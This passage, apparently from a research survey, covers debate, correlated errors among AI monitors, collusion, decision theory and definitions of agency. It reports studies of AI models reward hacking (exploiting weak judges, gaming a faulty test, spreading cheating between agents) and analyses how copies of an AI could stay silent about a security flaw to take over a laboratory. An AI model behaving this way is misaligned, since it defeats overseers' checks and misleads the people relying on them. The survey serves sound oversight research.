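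Sampling saves more work when the papers' own claims must be checked in the same way. Three levels of 99 subclaims each produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. A critic who samples at each level finds a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false argument 95 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. They also proved that no rules that use the human judge only for yes-or-no answers can do fundamentally better. All these theorems assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly.

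Real judges make mistakes, and debaters can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then fell much less. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

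The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for useful explanations. The judge voted eight times on each solution, which averages out random variation but does not correct a consistent preference for length.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics in five experiments with 507 people. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which still left them wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer did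 not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to prevent an AI from sabotaging research. The AI must have become good at debating, being good at debating must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its work must be able to tolerate some errors.

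### What independence is worth

As with the pharmacy's two morphine counts, the value of extra checks depends on whether they fail together, and this matters more as the number of checks grows. Suppose ten models review every order the pharmacy AI places, and each misses one fault in ten. The chance that all ten miss a given fault is one in ten billion if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same faults.

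Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in the drug database they all use, defeats every check 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise they miss faults independently, each with probability m. The probability that n checks all miss is

P(all n miss) = 0.02 + 0.98 × m^n

If each model still misses one fault in ten overall, m is about 0.082. Two checks then miss 2.65 per cent of faults together, and three miss 2.05 per cent. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same, so adding checks can't bring the total below 2 per cent. Ten checks fail together about 200 million times as often as they would if they were independent. Making each model check more thoroughly reduces only m. To get below 2 per cent, the hospital has to deal with the shared cause, for example by having one model take its data from the manufacturers instead.

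A trial can easily miss the shared cause. If each planted fault has a 2 per cent chance of triggering it, engineers who plant 100 faults have a 13 per cent chance of never triggering it (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If they use the same database to decide what counts as a fault, they will not discover that the database is wrong, however many faults they plant.

### Separate machines and separate mistakes

People who call two checkers "independent" can mean at least three things. They can mean that the checkers' misses are uncorrelated, which the multiplication above requires. They can mean that neither checker causally affects the other. Or they can mean that the checkers are different computations rather than one program running twice.

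Suppose the hospital runs two copies of one model in separate buildings, with no connection between them. Both read the same order, and neither uses any randomness. Neither copy can affect the other's verdict, but they perform the same calculation on the same input, so they miss exactly the same faults. If the model misses one fault in ten, so does the pair, whereas two uncorrelated checks with that error rate would miss only one in a hundred. Isolating the copies further can't help, because their similarity comes from training that happened before the model was copied.

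Using different programs to check one another may not prevent shared mistakes, because models from two companies may have learned the same wrong drug dose from the same textbook. But copies of one program can make uncorrelated mistakes if the mistakes come from chance in the evidence, as when each copy estimates a pharmacy's stock from its own random sample of drawers. Verdicts can be uncorrelated even when one depends on the other. For example, if a checker tossed a coin and repeated another checker's verdict on heads but reversed it on tails, its verdicts would be useless even though they were uncorrelated with the other's.

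### How similar models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so about 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

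Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. A hospital that chose both models because they came from different companies would have had two nearly identical checks.

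Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options that would fool people too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how similarity between models affects oversight. It measures similarity as agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, they are halfway from chance to complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

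Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. The effect shrank but remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is checking marks the resulting mistake as correct.

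Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so joint failures may still be becoming rarer, but the finding suggests they are doing so more slowly than each model's improvement would lead people to expect. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and models now well behind the best. The researchers could not make a model less similar to others without changing its abilities, so they could show only that similarity correlated with judges' scores.

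A panel of AI judges may be barely more accurate than its best member if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent by majority vote.

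Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was also worth about 2.6 votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so a different family helped more than a different prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at about 3.5 votes, and reports that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

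The effective number measures how informative the average vote is, but it can badly understate how often all the panel's members fail at once. In the pharmacy example with the faulty database, the correlation between any two checks is only about 0.18, so the ten checks are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. If 3.8 independent checks each missed one fault in ten, about 0.017 per cent of faults would get past all of them. The actual figure is 2 per cent, more than a hundred times higher.

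Mixing models still improves reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews research on software written by AI, including an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The gain depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

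### When agents see one another's work

Errors can also become correlated after training, through contact between AI systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

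Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. As a rough illustration, if two agents each cheated 7 per cent of the time independently, both would cheat in about 0.5 per cent of cases. If the second agent saw the first's accepted cheating and then cheated 94 per cent of the time, both would cheat in about 6.6 per cent of cases.

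Cheating spread among AI agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although the one they saw was almost always labelled "rejected". Even a rejected example shows other agents how to pass the test. In 12 networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled the work, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share of cheats to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings.

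Some models were more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one bad test, so the figures don't show how often an outbreak would start in ordinary work.

Discussion can also make judges more alike. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of one model to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those in the majority. Without that requirement, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of one model. Human judges gained from reading the debate, but gained nothing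 more from discussing it. These results favour collecting verdicts before the judges talk, especially when the judges are copies of one model.

### Could the checkers collude?

Vaid's agents copied what they saw. More capable AIs might deliberately cover for one another, and people who worry about this doubt that one untrusted AI can usefully check another. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can readily prevent such collusion. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in which he restates the argument, lists conditions that make collusion fragile:

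- there are many AIs, and a single defector is enough to expose the rest;
- they have different histories and opposed objectives;
- they can communicate only through a few limited channels;
- each makes one decision at a time and sees little of what the others do;
- they do not share knowledge of the wider situation.

Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Using different proposers and critics improves the quality of answers, and an AI that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results. One of Vaid's experiments supports starting afresh. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents whose record had been empty.

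Critics answer that AIs with different goals can still gain by cooperating against people. Suppose two AIs find a security flaw that would let them take over a laboratory. Each values controlling it at 1 and being shut out at 0. If both keep quiet, each has an even chance of control, which is worth 0.5. If either reports the flaw, people fix it and both AIs get 0. Debate makes the AIs' scores exactly opposed, but that doesn't help if they also care about something outside the debate.

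The laboratory could offer a reward for reporting that each AI values at 0.6, split equally if both report. An AI that takes the other's choice as fixed should then report, because it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 if the other stays quiet, and 0.3 instead of 0 if the other reports. But if the AIs are copies that reason identically, each may conclude that the other will make the same choice it does. Both reporting is then worth 0.3 to each and both staying quiet is worth 0.5, so they stay quiet. Restricting communication does not prevent this, because they never exchange a message.

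Adding critics helps only if their decisions differ. If ten critics each stay silent with probability 0.7, independently of one another, all ten stay silent about 3 per cent of the time. If they all reason alike, all ten stay silent 70 per cent of the time. A designer can count all copies of a model as one critic and add other models, but the studies of shared errors found that having different makers is weak evidence that models reason differently. Models trained on much the same text will also share much of their knowledge of the wider situation.

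Drexler claims that some arrangement prevents collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him, but they matter to a developer who has to choose an arrangement. His conditions cover the right things to vary, but he doesn't specify how much diversity is enough or how to measure it in AIs more capable than the people testing them. Two debaters built from one model, as in Kenton and colleagues' training, meet few of the conditions. A large group of specialised systems with separate histories would meet more.

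### What counts as a separate check

Multiplying the miss rates to get m^n is valid only if the misses are independent. Suppose the hospital releases an order if two "independent" checkers approve it, and otherwise sends it to the pharmacist. Two isolated copies of the same model qualify if "independent" means having no causal contact, but not if it means having uncorrelated errors. Whether errors are correlated also depends on the set of cases. Two models might miss different faults in routine orders but the same faults in every order for a new drug. Later sections cover attempts to define independence formally and whether whole alignment techniques might fail together.

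Li and colleagues' guarantee includes the phrase "whatever the other does", which means it compares one debater's options while holding the other's strategy fixed. If both debaters run on the same weights, it is unclear whether the comparison should assume that the other's choice stays the same when one debater chooses differently. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, and in the laboratory example the answer determines whether the AIs report the flaw.

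Both n, the number of checkers, and Drexler's count of separate actors depend on agent detection. Two copies could count as two agents or as one agent in two places, and a critic that starts a subagent to do its checking might count as one or two. *On heterogeneous objectives*, an essay about systems whose parts pursue different objectives, accepts that such a system can also be described as a single AI. A rule that requires three agents to approve an order gives different results depending on how the hospital counts agents.

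The problem of ontology identification arises in deciding what counts as a "fault", and in the judge's answer to the last question in a debate. A critic can win only by stating a fault in terms that the judge understands. If the pharmacy AI's plan harms patients through some process that people have no concept for, the critic may know this but be unable to say anything that the judge could check. Familiar words can also be ambiguous. A critic that objects to a permitted dose because it will make a particular patient ill wins if "safe" means that the patient stays well, but loses if it means that every dose is within its official limit.

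## How counterfactuals and agents have been defined so far

The pharmacy AI's limit on orders, the baseline of an impact penalty and the question that QACI inserts into the past all rely on counterfactuals. Almost every proposal also has to specify what counts as an agent. Researchers have exact definitions of counterfactuals and agents, but each definition requires someone to supply an input, such as a causal model or a list of variables.

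### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The standard account of counterfactuals comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his models, all chance comes from background variables that nobody observes. Every other variable has a function that gives its value from its direct causes and its own background variable. Anyone who has the functions can compute a counterfactual in three steps:

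1. Use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Replace the function for one variable with the value to imagine.
3. Recalculate the other variables, keeping the updated probabilities from step 1.

For the patient who did not recover, the doctor infers in step 1 that the patient has a weak immune system, imagines in step 2 that the patient had taken the drug, and works out in step 3 whether it would have helped.

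Predicting the effect of an intervention skips step 1, and experiments can check the prediction. But even perfect experimental data may not determine the answer to a counterfactual question. Suppose X is a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and N is a second fair coin that nobody sees. In model A, Y = N. In model B, Y = X xor N, so Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

| | Model A | Model B |
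|---|---|---|
| Observed pairs (X, Y) | All four equally likely | All four equally likely |
| Y after do(X = 0) or do(X = 1) | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| X after do(Y = 0) or do(Y = 1) | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| N, after seeing X = 0 and Y = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, if X had been 1 that time | 0 | 1 |

The models differ only in the last row. To test that row, someone would have to go back and change X while the hidden coin landed the same way.

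Now let X be whether the pharmacy AI sends an alert, and Y whether the pharmacist orders insulin. The hospital sends alerts at random for a year, and she orders on half the days with an alert and half the days without one. This fits both model A, in which the alerts make no difference to her, and model B, in which she orders only if there is an alert on half the days and only if there isn't on the rest. Today the AI sent an alert and she ordered 40 vials. If the AI may order no more than she would have ordered without the alert, its limit is 40 vials in model A and zero in model B. Another year of random alerts would not help to choose between the models.

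Data can narrow the range when an effect is strong. Suppose she orders on 90 per cent of days with an alert and 10 per cent of days without. Then, of the days when she got an alert and ordered, at most one in nine can be a day when she would have ordered anyway. Measuring the hidden variable also helps. If N were whether she had slept badly, the hospital could look separately at her response to alerts after bad nights and after good ones. Any remaining randomness would bring back the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

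Some proposals avoid this problem. The counterfactual oracle only has to predict what happens on average when nobody reads its forecast, and models A and B give the same averages. The problem does arise for a rule about what the pharmacist would have done today, and for Turner's question of who is responsible for a broken vase, because both concern a single case.

### Taking the smaller bill

Pearl's second step replaces a function with a constant. An AI that reasons about its own choice would have to do this to its own code, whose output is a mathematical fact. Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own code and that of its tiny universe:

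- The universe pays 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5.
- The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent returns 5, the universe pays x, and if the agent returns 10, it pays y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, it receives 5, and if it returns 10, it receives 0". An agent that searches for proofs for long enough finds a proof of P and so always returns 5, even though returning 10 would give it more.

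1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent's search then finds that proof, or another in which 5 looks better, and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by following steps 1 to 4.
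6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
7. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes five dollars.

The agent takes the smaller bill because it has proved that taking the ten-dollar bill would pay nothing, and the proof works only because the agent takes the smaller bill. Every step is valid, so more thought doesn't help. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the ten-dollar bill and so never sees what taking it would pay.

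The obvious repairs work only in part. An agent could look for the shortest proofs first and act on them. It would take the ten dollars here, because the genuine proof is very short. But in a universe that behaves the same way and has more complicated code, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely grows, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Making the agent only 95 per cent sure that it faces this choice doesn't help either, since the spurious proof can still work within that 95 per cent.

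An agent could also occasionally take each action at random and learn what the rare actions lead to. Like the oracle's erasures, this works only if the agent cannot predict when it will happen. Even then, a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare random event, so the agent learns that stealing has good results. If it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer sees this in the code and doesn't hire it.

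People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who is sure to take the ten dollars may find it absurd to imagine taking the five, but still concludes that taking the five would be worse. Nobody has turned the way people reason here into a procedure that reliably gives sensible answers.

### Choosing on behalf of every copy

In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, the agent imagines setting a different variable, the output of the function it computes. In the imagined case, that output changes everywhere something computes the function, so two copies of a program change their choices together, and an accurate prediction of the agent's choice changes with the choice.

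To do the calculation, an agent needs a model of everything that depends on the function's output. The theory assumes the agent has this model but gives no general method for building it. In the five-and-ten problem, a model in which the payment follows the output gives the right answer, but the agent could also use P as its model, which would give the wrong answer.

It is fairly clear what the model should contain when the agents are exact copies, but not when they are near copies. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over a similar program should fall off sharply as the two become less alike, and ask how that would work. The answer can change what an AI does. In the laboratory example from the previous section, two AIs have found a security flaw. Suppose each thinks that the other would match its choice with probability c, whichever choice it made. Reporting the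 flaw is then worth 0.3c + 0.6(1 − c), and staying quiet is worth 0.5c, so the AIs report if c is below 0.75 and stay quiet if it is above. For two models from successive training runs, c might be above or below 0.75. How often they have agreed in the past doesn't settle which, because that agreement may come from having seen the same evidence.

Updateless decision theory, an older, related proposal, deals with counterfactuals about what an agent sees. It tells an agent to do whatever it would have committed to before it saw anything. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one,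 or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p is always one half and she loses 25 cents each time. To play well with a low card, she therefore has to consider what would have happened with a high one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the theory requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation, whereas a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, described earlier, is one attempt to supply the missing model. Its hypotheses include wrong outputs of programs, so an AI can suppose that its own code returns something other than its actual output without contradicting itself. But even Ogren's 2025 version relies on the AI's hypotheses for the connection between a computation and the rest of the world, and functional decision theory simply assumes that connection.

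### Agents and devices

Definitions of agents often start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people explain some things by their mechanisms and others by their goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. One set of hypotheses describes a system as a device, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. Another describes it as an agent, which mostly takes the best action for some goal. If the two sets start out equally likely, then after watching the system,

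P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. An agent has one of only four goals, the four balloons, and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The reported probabilities give these odds:

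| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely have led there.

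The odds also depend on which hypotheses are compared. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. When the hypotheses included only agents that keep one goal, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals occasionally, and the odds favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

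Another weakness of the calculation is that it uses only what a system did, so it can attribute a purpose to something that achieved a result by luck. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for the goal of stopping the water, although it isn't trying to stop anything. Kosoy's measure of agency at least scores a program's whole policy, including its responses to situations that never arise.

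### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A shop that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't count as an agent.

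To test for this, they give every variable a companion variable called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. D is its choice to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position X matches D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing.

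The algorithm first finds out which mechanisms respond to which, by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed.

1. At the start, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. The mouse goes right.
2. Change q to 0.1, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The two probabilities swap and the mouse goes left, so its rule responds to the mechanism of U.
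3. Put q back and change p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The probabilities swap again and it goes left, so its rule also responds to the mechanism of X.

The next tests distinguish the mouse's goals from its means. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so it valued X only as a means to an end. U has no further effects to cut off, so the mouse's response to q passes this test. Finally, if the experimenter makes the ice carry the mouse left or right regardless of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to q either. This shows that it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve. The algorithm labels D as a decision and U as its goal.

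A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most AIs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't. The same is true of the pharmacy AI's antibiotics script. If the supplier's system changed so that an order for 20 boxes cancelled 20 boxes, the script would keep sending the same order that night, though over a month the AI might notice and rewrite it.

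This approach exposed a gap in an earlier safety argument. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others suggested that a system recommending articles should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no reason to change those opinions. But developers often build such a model from records of how past users reacted to recommendations. If articles began to shift opinions differently, the records would change, which would change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the system's policy. By the test above, the system is therefore influencing its users' opinions for a purpose.

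How an agent adapts also shows what it has learned about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a procedure for recovering the probabilities in a causal model from an ideal agent's choices. The experimenter mixes two environments in which different actions are best, and looks for the mixture at which the agent switches from one action to the other. If it switches when the first environment has probability 0.2 and the second has probability 0.8, the best action's advantage in the first environment must be four times the other action's advantage in the second, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The procedure recovers only probabilities under intervention, so it could not distinguish the two coin models.

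### Measuring goal-directedness

The mouse test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. For a goal U, they imagine agents of every level of competence. An agent with competence β that sees s takes action d with a probability proportional to e^(β × E[U | d, s]), so β = 0 means acting at random and a large β means almost always taking the best action. The score for a single decision is

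MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

where π_β is the imagined agent's probability for the action actually taken, and n is the number of possible actions. The score is the evidence, in natural logarithms, for pursuit of the goal over random choice.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts a success rate of 80 per cent. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because its choices would depend just as much on where the cheese is.

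Easy goals give lower scores. In a small grid world with a cliff, an ideal agent heading for a single goal square scored 37.8. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal to four squares, the score fell to 18.9, because many routes would now have succeeded. When they let the algorithm search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved just like an agent whose only goals were those squares.

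The score depends on which variables a goal can refer to. If goals can refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. A language model would then score highly for the goal of writing the text it writes. If the tester leaves out the variable the system is optimizing, the score can be far too low.

For language models, there is the further problem that failure may show a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what its own abilities should allow:

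GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the predicted result if the model used its abilities fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 per cent. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 17. If separate tests show that a model measures well enough to average 16.8, but its towers average 16.35, its score is (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀) = (16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.75.

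They tested eight models in spring 2025, all well behind today's best, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, possibly reaching 1 within the margin of error. Models often lost points by taking too few measurements, although they could estimate heights well when that was the whole task. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

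A high score on the assigned goal can hide other influences on an agent's behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes. The model reached the goal in every run when it needed a key to open a door. After they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model might have had a weak preference for keys, or a habit learned from games in which keys matter.

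Looking inside the model may help to show whether a bad move came from a poor choice or from an inaccurate map of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where it and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some moves that look aimless from outside may be reasonable given what the model represents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that better measurement is unlikely to settle such cases because the ambiguities are conceptual, and that a working definition of goal-directedness has to rest on simulations of social practices.

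### Does detecting agents reduce to counterfactuals?

*Discovering Agents* suggests that anyone who had chosen the variables and could work out what would happen under each change would need no separate theory of agents, because its algorithm would find them. The algorithm uses only the results of interventions, so it gives the same answer for both coin models. Kenton and colleagues prove that it labels every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that no two agents share a goal.

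However, what counts as the decision or the goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are right or wrong. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the readings instead makes it the goal. Each answer makes sense for its own model. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody has to label certain variables as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example with those labels, but none in essentially the same model without them.

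Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent depends on four prior choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The first two choices fit the proposed reduction because both concern variables, but the last two fit less well. Suppose a language model reads in its prompt that a tool now works differently, and changes its plan. It has adapted to a change in the world, but it has also followed one fixed rule from inputs to actions, as a thermostat does. Two people could therefore agree on every variable and result and still disagree about whether the model is an agent.

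A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret. If the cheese moves and the mouse keeps going right, the mouse may have no goal, or it may not have noticed the move. The algorithm assumes that the system can learn of each change. Checking this assumption for an AI requires finding out what the AI knows, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The same difficulty arises with people, since a tired pharmacist who misses a change in the ordering system is still an agent.

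The reduction fails more clearly when two agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that shares a person's goal, though only the person knows what the goal is. Their algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They believe it gets the causal structure right and errs only in matching decisions to agents, which they hope to fix. But alignment aims for AI that shares our goals, and an AI that has to obey a person must be able to tell the person's decisions from its own. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choices affect its goal only through how another agent responds to its policy.

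Copies of a program bring back the problem of logical counterfactuals. To find out whether one decision rule responds to another, the algorithm has to change one and leave the other free. Suppose a laboratory has two copies of one AI, each wanting control for itself. If a decision rule means whatever code is on a particular machine, engineers can edit one machine and watch the other. The algorithm can then treat the copies as two agents, and each does best to report the security flaw. If a decision rule means the output of the program they share, nobody can change it for one copy alone. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables that can logically vary separately, so the two rules would have to become one variable and the copies one decision-maker. Both copies then do best to stay quiet.

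## How shared concepts and independence have been defined so far

Every test for agents in the previous section starts from a list of variables that someone has chosen. A person and an AI may choose different lists, and an AI may replace its own list as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem this replacement causes for an agent whose goal refers to one model of the world. Suppose the agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can't plan until it works out what its goal now means.

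An agent could avoid this by pursuing a goal defined by its own sensor readings, which it can keep using even if its model changes. De Blanc rejected that option because an agent meant to heat a room, for example, may tamper with the thermometer instead.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

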